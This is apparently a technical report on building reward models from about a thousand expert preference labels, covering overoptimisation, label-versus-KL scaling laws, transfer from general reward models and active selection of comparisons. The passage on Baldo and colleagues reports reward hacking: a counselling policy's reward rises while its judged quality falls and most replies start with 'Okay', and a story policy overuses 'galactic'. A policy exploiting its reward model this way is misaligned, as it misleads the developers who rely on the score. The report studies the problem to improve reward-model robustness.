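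| Training | Loss on held-back comparisons | Improvement on chance (0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Training for four passes took as many updates as training on four times the data, but it reduced the loss by less than a quarter as much and left the gold reward unchanged. The extra passes did no harm, so this experiment shows the limits of reusing data but does not show overfitting.

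Later reports disagree about whether training on the same data more than once does harm. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, describes reward models that memorised their training data and suffered a "catastrophic collapse" on a second pass. Cohere responded by training in two stages. The first was a single pass over about 4 million comparisons labelled by other reward models, and the second used about 350,000 better comparisons, labelled with a mixture of human and model judgements. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that one pass is common practice but that several recent projects had strong results with two or more. Its experiments used one to three passes over two sets of comparisons, one of 270,000 labelled by GPT-4o and one of 80,000 drawn from existing preference datasets. Training on only part of either set made the reward models worse.

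Neither report concerns a thousand expert labels, but *MedGUIDE* (2025) comes nearer. Six medical and biological experts rated 500 multiple-choice questions on five criteria, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on those ratings for five passes before rating the remaining 15,500 questions. The model was never used to train a policy, so its success as a rater is not evidence of how it would hold up under optimisation. Repeated passes also risk overfitting, because the pairwise loss keeps widening the score gaps on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A team with few labels can check the loss on held-back comparisons after each pass and keep the best version, although a test set of 267 will reveal only large differences.

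The 2,000-comparison threshold may well not apply to current models, because the proxies of 2022 started from small GPT-3 models, most of them far weaker than the language models developers use now. A network that already represents a feature such as "warns of a dangerous interaction" needs labels only to learn how much that feature should count, while a weaker network must also learn the feature itself from the labels. However, Gao and colleagues found that their larger proxies did not need many fewer comparisons than the small ones to pass the threshold. They add that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an accident of their set-up.

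*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) shows how much the starting model can matter, in a much simpler task. Its reward models judged recordings of a video-game agent and were meant to prefer those in which the agent reached a particular jump pad. A reward model built on the agent's own trained network was right about 90% of the time after 100 comparisons. One built on a random network was erratic, and its accuracy for one of the two pads tested fell to about 20% with more comparisons. It had probably learned to prefer short recordings from one starting position, because 84% of the successful runs to that pad began there.

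With human labels, accuracy shows no threshold at larger dataset sizes. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many labels added only about three points. Each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8 points. The smallest dataset was still six times as large as the specialist budget allows.

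### One law for labels and KL divergence

Gao and colleagues could describe how the gold reward changes with KL divergence, but not with the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule that covers both. With M labelled comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Under this rule, optimising further once K exceeds log M brings no further gain, and neither does adding labels while K is below log M.

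Their theory treats optimisation as picking one item from a long list. Every possible answer has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers suitable. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M, and the smaller applies.

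The first limit uses a standard inequality. The average of any quantity f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Let f be t × (reward − μ), for some positive t. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so the reward of the answer it picks follows the normal distribution, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. That gives

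t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, leaves gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from counting the answers that the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at μ. The policy can do no better than pick the best suitable answer that appeared in a comparison. The best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average, and setting n = 1 + 2pM gives the limit. Random errors in the labels don't affect this argument, since they can only make the best answer harder to find.

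Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can get within a constant factor of the limit. Their construction compares every pair in a small set of answers, unlike an ordinary preference dataset. A more serious limitation is that the theory treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated. Comparing two answers about ibuprofen then gives no information about a third, and the fraction p only crudely represents what a real reward model learns from shared features. The evidence for the law therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

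Those experiments also used AI labels, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family as the gold judge. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained in a single pass on M comparisons of answers to general chatbot prompts, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, drawing up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They repeated the test with "tilting", a calculation that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they added noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

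They then fitted a straight line against √log M and against other functions of M. R² measures the fit and equals 1 when the line is perfect:

| Proxy and labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B, noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B, noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B, noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
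| 1.7B, noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B, clean | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The experiments rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as √log M with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones, and a significance test can't separate the two. For the two larger proxies, the test favours √log M with clean labels. Expert labels are noisy too, and the agreement in ClinAlign suggests that about 18% of physicians' labels are wrong, a rate between those of the clean and noisy runs.

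The fitted line for the gain is a + b√log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so the ratio of the gains from two label sets depends on the intercept a. Increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.83 to 3.55. If a were zero, the gain would rise by only a quarter. If a were −2b, it would nearly double, from 0.83b to 1.55b. If a were −2.5b, it would more than triple, and the first 500 or so comparisons would bring no gain. A high R² shows that the line is straight but does not determine the intercept.

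Differences between gains are safer to use because the intercept cancels out. Going from 1,500 to 3,000 labels adds 0.125b, while going from 150,000 to 300,000 adds 0.099b. At specialist rates, the first doubling costs about $56,000 and the second about $5.6 million. By this law, extra expert labels add the most gain per dollar when the set is small.

The theory also gives a recommended KL budget of about log(pM). With 3,000 comparisons, the budget is 8.0 if p is 1, which allows about 8,000 draws in best-of-N, and 3.4 if p is 0.01, which allows about 80. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula can't set the limit for a particular project. It implies that, whatever p is, a hundred times as many labels raise the recommended budget by log 100, or 4.6. In best-of-N, this means about a hundred times as many draws before overoptimisation sets in. The published fits concern the height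 of the peak, so this prediction about its position has less support.

The results also help test the old threshold of 2,000. The fits used ten values of M, spaced evenly in √log M, so about three of them lie at or below 2,000. If the gain had stayed at zero up to 2,000 and then risen steadily, a straight line through the ten points would have had an R² of about 0.96. With clean labels, the smallest proxy's fit had an R² of 0.99, which makes such a flat start unlikely. The fits with noisy labels, at 0.95 to 0.96, don't rule it out. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels have to average out before the pattern becomes clear, which would hurt a team most when it has few labels.

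The results for the smallest training sets are hard to apply to expert data because of two features of the set-up. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so 3,000 comparisons cover only ten prompts, while an expert panel would probably judge thousands of different questions. Each training update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest reward model received one update and the 3,000-comparison model received five. Both features probably make small sets look worse than they need to. Aouad and colleagues say the next step is to test with human preferences and with an actually trained policy.

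### Do expert-trained reward models fail sooner?

Specialist label sets are small, and they come from fields where good answers may be harder to recognise. Either difference could make a reward model trained on them break down earlier than a general-purpose one. The experiments with AI judges support the first explanation, because fewer comparisons give a lower peak and stronger overoptimisation even when the source of labels is held constant.

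The field could make the problem better or worse. In medicine, a wrong dose or the wrong side of the body can be all that makes one of two nearly identical answers worse, while differences in style appear in every sentence. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes the consequences for AI models that answer questions about medical images. Because expert comparisons are expensive, developers often label a dataset's reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser, without a judge comparing them. Reference answers are usually shorter and more structured. The models learned to copy that style, and their accuracy on the preference pairs rose while their medical accuracy did not. More pairs of the same kind would have had the same flaw, so the amount of data was not the cause.

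A specialist policy, however, may have to answer only a narrow range of questions. A thousand comparisons cover more of the questions about drug interactions than of everything people ask a chatbot. In Aouad and colleagues' terms, a narrow field has a larger p, and the same number of labels would support more optimisation.

The nearest thing to a test with expert labels comes from the health company Sword Health, where Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026) trained a counselling policy against a reward model built on about 30,000 samples from clinical psychologists' annotations. They tracked the policy on MindEval, a benchmark in which one AI model plays the patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. The reward kept rising through 200 training steps, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended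 at 3.37. Scores from two other AI judges on the same conversations also fell. By the end, about 60% of the policy's replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none.

So a reward model trained on 30,000 expert-based samples, more than 20 times what the $50,000 budget buys, can still be overoptimised. In the same study, Baldo and colleagues also trained a story-writing policy against a reward model based on non-specialist human readers' preferences between stories. The policy's score on an AI-judged writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story it wrote contained the word "galactic". The two declines can't show which reward model was weaker, because they are on different scales and in different fields, and the reward models came from different sources.

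Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs aimed at the bad habits they had found. The policy's quality again rose and then fell, this time mostly because it developed new bad habits. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. No psychologist judged the new pairs, so this isn't evidence that more expert labels would fail to help. An AI judge had flagged the bad habits, and the preferred answers also had to score well on the old reward model.

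General-purpose reward models fail in the same way. Lambert describes an experiment that Bai and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2022 with labels from crowd workers. They split the data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer came with gains in the second's. The counselling policy peaked before the end of its training, by which point it had produced about 102,000 answers, and this suggests an earlier failure. However, the two projects used different starting models, training methods and judges, and the non-specialist story-writing policy also declined within 102,000 answers.

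Reward models trained on small sets of expert labels plausibly fail sooner than general-purpose ones, because small label sets of any kind do worse. There is no good evidence that labels from experts, or from expert fields, make a reward model fail sooner than the same number of labels from elsewhere. No known published experiment directly compares expert-trained and general-purpose reward models.

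A proper test would train four reward models from the same starting model: one on expert labels for specialist questions, one on crowd labels for the same questions, one on crowd labels for everyday questions, and one on a much larger general set. The first three would use equal numbers of labels, and the fourth would show the effect of size. Experts, or crowd judges for the everyday questions, would then have to compare each optimised policy's answers with the starting policy's at several distances from the starting policy. With five distances and 200 comparisons at each, the four models would need 4,000 judgements. At $37.50 each, these would cost $150,000, which is three times the label budget and excludes the cost of the training labels.

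## Starting from a general-purpose reward model

A team with 1,066 expert labels can start with a reward model that others have trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of general comparisons, then fine-tune it on those labels. The general model already ranks a clear, relevant answer above a muddled one, so the pharmacist's labels only have to correct it where pharmacists judge differently. Those corrections may be large, since the physicians in ClinAlign often disagreed with lay users.

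### What to keep and what to retrain

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. Adapter training freezes those weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the thin matrices could be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If LoRA is applied to four such weight matrices in each of 32 layers, the adapter has about 8.4 million weights. The most restrictive option retrains only the 4,096 weights of the scoring layer and freezes the rest of the network.

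The scoring layer is simple enough to show why fewer free weights need fewer labels. Let x₁ be the difference between answers A and B on the first feature, x₂ the difference on the second, and so on for k features. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

Assume that the features are uncorrelated. If a fitted weight misses its best value by e, the loss on new comparisons rises by about ½he². Here h is the average of P(1 − P)x², which measures how much a typical comparison reveals about that weight. With n labels, e² averages about 1/(nh). The h cancels, so each fitted weight adds 1/(2n) to the loss, and k of them add

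extra loss ≈ k/(2n)

With 1,066 labels, fitting five weights adds 0.002 to the loss and fitting 100 adds 0.047. If specialists are right 82% of the time, a perfect reward model would have a loss of 0.47, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Fitting 100 weights therefore cancels about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. Fitting about 470 would cancel all of it, though the formula is only rough with so few labels per weight. The formula doesn't apply to fitting all 4,096 weights, because 1,066 labels are too few to determine them.

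Leaving a weight at the general model's value avoids this cost but brings a different one. If the experts' weight differs from the general one by d, the loss is higher by ½hd². Refitting the weight pays off only when that exceeds 1/(2n), which means

n > 1/(hd²)

A small expert set can correct large mistakes in the general model but not subtle ones. A typical h is 0.2 when the feature differences have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the experts don't care about length, but in the general model one standard deviation of extra length turns an even comparison into 62 to 38 (d = 0.5). Refitting the length weight then starts to help after 20 labels. If the extra length shifts the comparison only to 52.5 to 47.5 (d = 0.1), refitting needs 500 labels to help, and at half that d it needs 2,000.

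This calculation holds only if the team knows which weights need refitting. Searching all 4,096 to find them would again risk picking features that match the labels by luck. It is safer to penalize distance from the general model's weights, so that a weight moves far only when many labels support the change.

Adapters and full fine-tuning need similar restraint, usually a small learning rate and few updates, because a thousand labels can't determine 8.4 million weights either. Developers accept the extra trainable weights because a scoring layer can only reweight features the network already computes. If no combination of those features picks out dangerous drug interactions, retraining the scoring layer won't help. Published studies comparing the three options at different numbers of expert labels are hard to find, so a team has to test them on its own held-out comparisons.

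### Preference pretraining

A general reward model can learn from far more comparisons than any expert panel could label, because public votes and synthetic comparisons are cheap. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) pretrained Qwen2.5 models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes from users as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions on three smaller datasets and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same models without this pretraining.

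Eight of their tests have checkable answers, in subjects such as maths, coding and science. The table gives the average accuracy over those eight, after a correction for length and formatting:

| Fine-tuning data | Source of labels | 7B, no pretraining | 7B, pretrained | 72B, no pretraining | 72B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 | trained annotators | 67.3% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
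| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | GPT-4 | 68.1% | 70.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 | people and AI models | 72.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% |

Pretraining helped most where labels were fewest. For the larger model it added 5.2 points with 7,000 labels, 3.3 with 100,000 and 0.8 with 800,000. With pretraining, 7,000 labels gave better results than 100,000 without it. (The gains of over 10% that Wang and colleagues mention are relative. A rise from 70.5% to 78.8% on a coding test counts as 11.7%.)

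The three datasets differ in source and quality as well as size, so comparing them isn't a clean test of how many labels a pretrained model needs. None of the labels came from professionals judging work in their own field, although Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 labels expert annotations. Even the smallest dataset is more than six times as large as the one the specialist budget can buy.

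The source of the pretraining data also mattered. Reward models trained on 800,000 pairs from Quora or Reddit did worse than one trained on the same number from Stack Exchange. A model trained only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board did nearly as well on general tests, scoring 75.0% against 76.7% on one of them, so preferences learned in a specialist field can carry over to everyday questions. An expert team needs general preferences to carry over to a specialist field, which seems to require a large model. As pretraining went on, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all the subjects with checkable answers, while the 7-billion one got worse on graduate-level science questions and the 1.5-billion one improved on none of the subjects.

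Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrained reward models without any judgements of quality. Their method, POLAR, shows the reward model a reference answer and two others, one written by the same language model as the reference and one by a different model. It learns to give a higher score to the answer from the same model as the reference. The texts came from 184 language models and training checkpoints. Company staff with "relevant professional expertise" then ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts, which came mostly from general-purpose datasets. In this second stage, the best answer served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst.

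Pretraining alone gave the 1.8-billion-parameter version an accuracy of 66.3% on a general preference benchmark, and fine-tuning raised it to 74.0%. Dou and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against several 7-billion-parameter reward models. The policy's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 59.7 with a conventional reward model trained on the staff's rankings, to 60.8 when the reward model also saw reference answers, and to 63.2 when it had also been through POLAR pretraining. The reward models without POLAR pretraining had been competitive on preference tests, and their weakness showed only when they were used to train a policy. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can therefore greatly understate the benefit of pretraining.

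The most striking result is for science and technology questions, where POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. Much of that lead probably comes from the reference answer. Scoring answers only by how similar their text was to the reference, using an OpenAI embedding model, was right 72.9% of the time. An expert team would have to pay specialists to write such references or take them from an AI model, as Dou and colleagues did when training policies. All of their results also depend on 150,000 ranked examples, about 140 times the specialist budget, so they don't show how well POLAR would do with a thousand.

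### Merging with a specialist language model

Language models trained on medical or legal text are easier to obtain than expert comparisons. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, used such a model to add knowledge to a reward model without further training. They took a general reward model and a specialist language model that had both started from the same network, and averaged their weights:

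merged weight = λ × specialist's weight + (1 − λ) × reward model's weight

The merged model kept the reward model's scoring layer unchanged. The general reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on UltraFeedback's AI labels, and λ was 0.35. Merging it with one of two maths models raised its accuracy on RewardBench's maths comparisons from 68.2% to 85.2%. When the merged model was used to pick the best of 16 answers to school maths problems, the share of correct picks rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. Merging with a coding model raised accuracy on code comparisons from 78.9% to 84.3% but made no difference to results when the model was used to choose among 16 programs.

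Choosing λ takes a small labelled set, so Lin and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning on that set would work as well. Their sets came from an existing benchmark and, judging by the reported percentages, probably had fewer than a hundred comparisons in each field. Fine-tuning on the maths set raised accuracy on RewardBench's maths comparisons by only half a point. With so few labels, fitting λ alone worked better than fine-tuning billions of parameters, as we would expect from the formula for extra loss.

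Lin and colleagues tested only maths and code, where correct answers are easy to check, and they didn't train a policy against the merged models. *Training-free LLM Merging for Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports a test in medicine, but with ordinary language models instead of reward models. Merging two medical models, one trained on English data and one on Chinese, improved both. Adding a maths model then slightly lowered performance in both medicine and maths. It is still unclear whether a general reward model and a medical language model are close enough to merge well.

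### How general reward models judge legal answers

A good score on one general benchmark doesn't guarantee good scores on others, or good judgement in a specialist field. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent gain on other benchmarks. After pretraining and fine-tuning on 800,000 comparisons, WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter model picked the correct answer to graduate-level science questions only 63.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

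*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for law. It contains 1,331 comparisons on Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote scoring criteria for each question, and fixed rules or a language model scored the answers. An annotator then checked each pair, and the team kept only pairs where the human and automatic verdicts matched. This probably makes the test easier for AI judges, because it removes pairs the automatic scorer got wrong.

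General language models, prompted to choose the better answer, did best. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9% and GPT-5.5 83.7%. The best conventional reward model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, scored 78.1%, although it scores 93.7% on RewardBench. Skywork's Llama-based model scored 70.9%, and an older Skywork model 67.0%. Huang and colleagues also had ten judges each pick the best of four answers to questions from two other legal benchmarks. Without selection, answers averaged 51.0. Using the Qwen3-based Skywork model to select answers raised the average to 52.4, while using the older Skywork model lowered it to 50.9. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 54.3.

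Huang and colleagues then trained their own legal reward models. They collected questions with reference answers, about 33,000 from judicial examinations and 6,000 from an existing legal dataset, and sampled six answers to each from two language models. GPT-5.2 scored the answers against the reference, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question formed a pair. The 39,000 training labels therefore came from an AI rather than experts. GPT-5.2 matched the benchmark's verified labels 88.7% of the time when it had reference answers, so the training labels were probably decent but imperfect.

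| Legal judge | Built on Qwen3-8B | Built on Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model, no training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| The same, with reference answers | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Conventional reward model, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Conventional reward model, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative reward model, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative reward model, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

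A conventional reward model built on the newer Qwen3 and trained on all 39,000 pairs did worse than Qwen3 prompted without any training. With the weaker Qwen2.5, training on 6,000 pairs improved the score by seven points, and the other 33,000 pairs added nothing. Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, gained three to five points from the full set. For Qwen3, supplying a reference answer during judging helped twice as much as training did. Each of these results has a margin of error of about two and a half points.

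The training pairs may be part of the problem. They contrast the best and worst of six answers from two models, whereas the benchmark draws on about 30 models and includes pairs that are much closer in quality. Adding more of these easy training pairs would do little to improve a reward model's accuracy on close ones.

Huang and colleagues advise using strong general language models as legal judges, but the best of these judges were also much larger than the reward models. At equal size, the general reward model did better. The Skywork model, built on Qwen3-8B, beat the prompted Qwen3-8B by 2.5 points. It also beat the conventional reward model that Huang and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B on 39,000 AI-labelled legal pairs, 78.1% to 73.0%, so millions of general comparisons helped more than the legal ones. Huang and colleagues trained directly from language models and didn't report results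 from starting with the Skywork model, which is the experiment that matters most to a team with a small expert set.

### Inherited preferences

Transfer helps when experts and lay judges mostly want the same things from an answer and the general model has been trained on enough data to detect them. Wang and colleagues tracked how their models treated answer length during pretraining. Early on, the models were right on 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those where voters preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second slowly rose. The models favoured length more than the voters did throughout, but the gap shrank with more data and larger models. Extensive pretraining can therefore reduce a bias that a thousand expert labels would be too few to fix.

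Fine-tuning can also undo some of that benefit. After pretraining alone, Wang and colleagues' models scored about 90% on a test of detecting factual errors inserted into good answers. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 82% after fine-tuning on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels and 79% after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback. A medical team would want to keep this ability, so it should repeat such a test after fine-tuning.

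Reference answers add a bias toward their own style. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence. A correct answer with nearly the same wording scored −1.3, while a correct answer that counted the letters first scored −6.5. Wrong answers scored below −9, so the ranking was right, but a policy trained on these scores would be strongly rewarded for copying the reference's style.

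When a general model's unwanted bias is easy to measure, a team can correct it with very few weights. Wang and colleagues separate style from content in their tests by predicting each verdict from the reward gap and the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. An expert team could fit the same five weights to its own labels. A negative weight on length would offset the general model's bias toward long answers. A bias toward confident wording is harder to correct this way because the team needs a reliable measure of confidence.

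The correction also fails if the experts' own choices favour length, as the clinicians' choices on MOOVE did. A team can check for the problem by splitting its test comparisons by whether the expert chose the longer or the shorter answer. If experts chose the shorter answer in 40% of 267 test comparisons, that group has 107 comparisons, and an accuracy of 70% on it has a margin of error of about nine points. A gap as wide as the one early in Wang and colleagues' pretraining, 82% against 57%, would be easy to see.

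## Choosing which comparisons to have labelled

Language models generate candidate answers for almost nothing, so a team that can afford 1,066 training labels can easily prepare 20,000 comparisons and must then choose which ones the specialists will label. The default is to choose at random. Active selection means choosing the comparisons whose labels should improve the reward model most. A general-purpose reward model already ranks many pairs the way a specialist would, and spending $37.50 to confirm one of those rankings improves it very little.

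In each round, the policy writes several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and the team pairs up the answers to each prompt. Ten answers per prompt make 45 pairs, so 500 prompts give 22,500 comparisons. The current reward model scores every answer, and a selection rule uses the scores to rank the pairs. Specialists judge a batch from the top of the ranking, perhaps 50 pairs. The team then refits the reward model to all the labels so far and starts again with new prompts. In batches of 50, the specialist budget lasts 21 rounds.

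### What one verdict reveals

If the team trains only the scoring layer, it is fitting an ordinary logistic regression to x, the list of feature differences between the two answers, as Liu and colleagues note. This lets the team calculate how much a label should reveal before paying for it. The standard measure is the Fisher information, a table with one row and one column for each weight:

I = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

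The sum runs over the labelled comparisons, and p is the predicted chance that A wins. The outer product x xᵀ is a table with xⱼ times xₖ in row j and column k. The formula comes from differentiating the log-probability of the verdicts twice with respect to the weights, so it measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. With enough labels, the inverse of I approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the fitted weights.

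The information in a label depends on how much the two responses' features differ and on p(1 − p), the variance of the verdict, where p is the probability that the expert prefers the response with the higher reward. Reward gaps of 0, 2 and 4 give p = 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and p(1 − p) = 0.25, 0.105 and 0.018. If the features differ equally, a label on a pair with a gap of 4 carries about a fourteenth as much information as a label on a pair with no gap.

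The other is the size of the feature difference, x. Suppose both answers to the warfarin question warn about bleeding and differ only in a few words. The reward gap is close to zero, so the pharmacist's verdict is as uncertain as it could be. But x is also close to zero, and so is x xᵀ, so we learn almost nothing from the verdict about how much any feature should count.

To rank the candidates, the team has to reduce the table I to one number. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, uses the logarithm of its determinant. The larger the determinant, the smaller the region of weights that are still plausible. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

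1 + p(1 − p) × v, where v = xᵀ I⁻¹ x

Here v is the variance of the current estimate of that pair's reward gap. A comparison scores high if its verdict is hard to predict and the model has little evidence about the features on which the two answers differ.

For example, suppose a reward model has two features, "warns of a danger" and length, with current weights of 1 and 0. The labels so far come mostly from pairs that differ in length, so the information is 20 for the length weight and only 1 for the warning weight, and the determinant of the information matrix is 20.

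| Candidate pair | Difference in warning | Difference in length | p(1 − p) | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers warn, one is much longer | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 21.00 |
| One answer warns, the other doesn't | 2 | 0 | 0.105 | 28.40 |
| Nearly identical answers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 20.05 |

The second pair is the best buy even though the model predicts its winner with 88% confidence.

When only one weight is uncertain, the most informative pair is never a near-tie. A larger feature difference raises x² but lowers p(1 − p), and their product peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the predicted winner has a 92% chance of being preferred. With many features, though, two answers can differ greatly and still nearly tie because their strengths offset each other, so both the feature difference and p(1 − p) are large. For example, one answer might give the right warning in a single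 curt line, while the other might be thorough but omit the warning.

When there are fewer labels than weights, the determinant of I is always zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry of I, which amounts to assuming that the weights are probably not huge.

### Other ways to rank the pairs

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest alternative, selects the pairs whose predicted probability is nearest to one half and ignores their features. It therefore can't distinguish pairs that the training data indicate are close calls from pairs about which the training data provide no information.

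A team can train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting weights and look for pairs on which their predictions disagree. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes two ways to choose these pairs. One takes the pair whose predictions have the highest variance across the ensemble. The other uses information gain, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If four reward models all give the first option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If two models give it 90% and two give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but each model's own uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Uncertainty sampling would rate the two pairs equally because the averaged prediction is 50%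 for both.

Zhou and Biyik object to ensembles mainly because training many large networks takes a lot of compute. For language models, sharing one network and training many small scoring heads on top of it takes much less.

Double Thompson sampling also needs an ensemble, but it aims to find the best answer to a prompt rather than to rank all the candidates. The team draws one reward model from the ensemble at random and takes the answer it scores highest. The team then does the same with another randomly drawn reward model, repeating this second draw if it produces the same answer. The judge compares the two answers. Because the aim is to find the best answer, few labels go to answers that every reward model already scores low.

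Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from yet another aim, which is to get the winner right in every pair. For each pair they calculate the estimated reward gap and a margin of error around it. If the interval excludes zero, the winner is already clear and another label would be wasted, however wide the interval is. Otherwise they measure how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

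remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated gap|

The pair with the largest value goes to the judge next. Three invented pairs show how this near-tie rule differs from the others:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | p(1 − p) × margin² | Margin − gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.18 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Uncertainty sampling selects pair 3, which has the smallest gap, although the model's estimate of that gap is already precise. A rule based on the margin of error alone selects pair 1, whose winner is already clear. The near-tie rule selects pair 2. D-optimal selection, which ranks pairs by the fourth column, also selects pair 2, but pair 1 is a close second.

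Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large. If 100 comparisons share no features, and 99 have a reward gap of 1 while the last has a gap of 0.1, a rule that only narrows the widest margins of error keeps requesting labels for all 100 until the hardest is settled. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes about 100/0.1², or 10,000 labels. The near-tie rule stops labelling each easy pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200 labels.

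Half of those 200 labels still go to one pair, which is a poor use of expert time. The two answers differ in reward by 0.1, so judges prefer the better one 52.5% of the time. Confirming that preference from votes on the pair itself would take about 1,500 votes, more than the specialist budget covers. The benefit would also be tiny, since a policy that gives the worse answer loses only 0.1 of reward. Training a useful reward model doesn't require getting every winner right, and the stricter goal adds work on the pairs where mistakes lose the least reward.

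In practice, answers share features, so a label on one close pair helps with others. Zhao and Jun tested the near-tie rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which have crowd labels. They froze a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained only a scoring layer, and collected labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the near-tie rule gave more accurate reward models than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal selection and two other rules. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun say their D-optimal rule did not use the labels already collected, so it may have been a weak version.

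Each reward model also picked the best of eight answers, and two other reward models judged the chosen answers. The near-tie rule was again ahead, but its lead over D-optimal selection was smaller, and some confidence intervals included zero.

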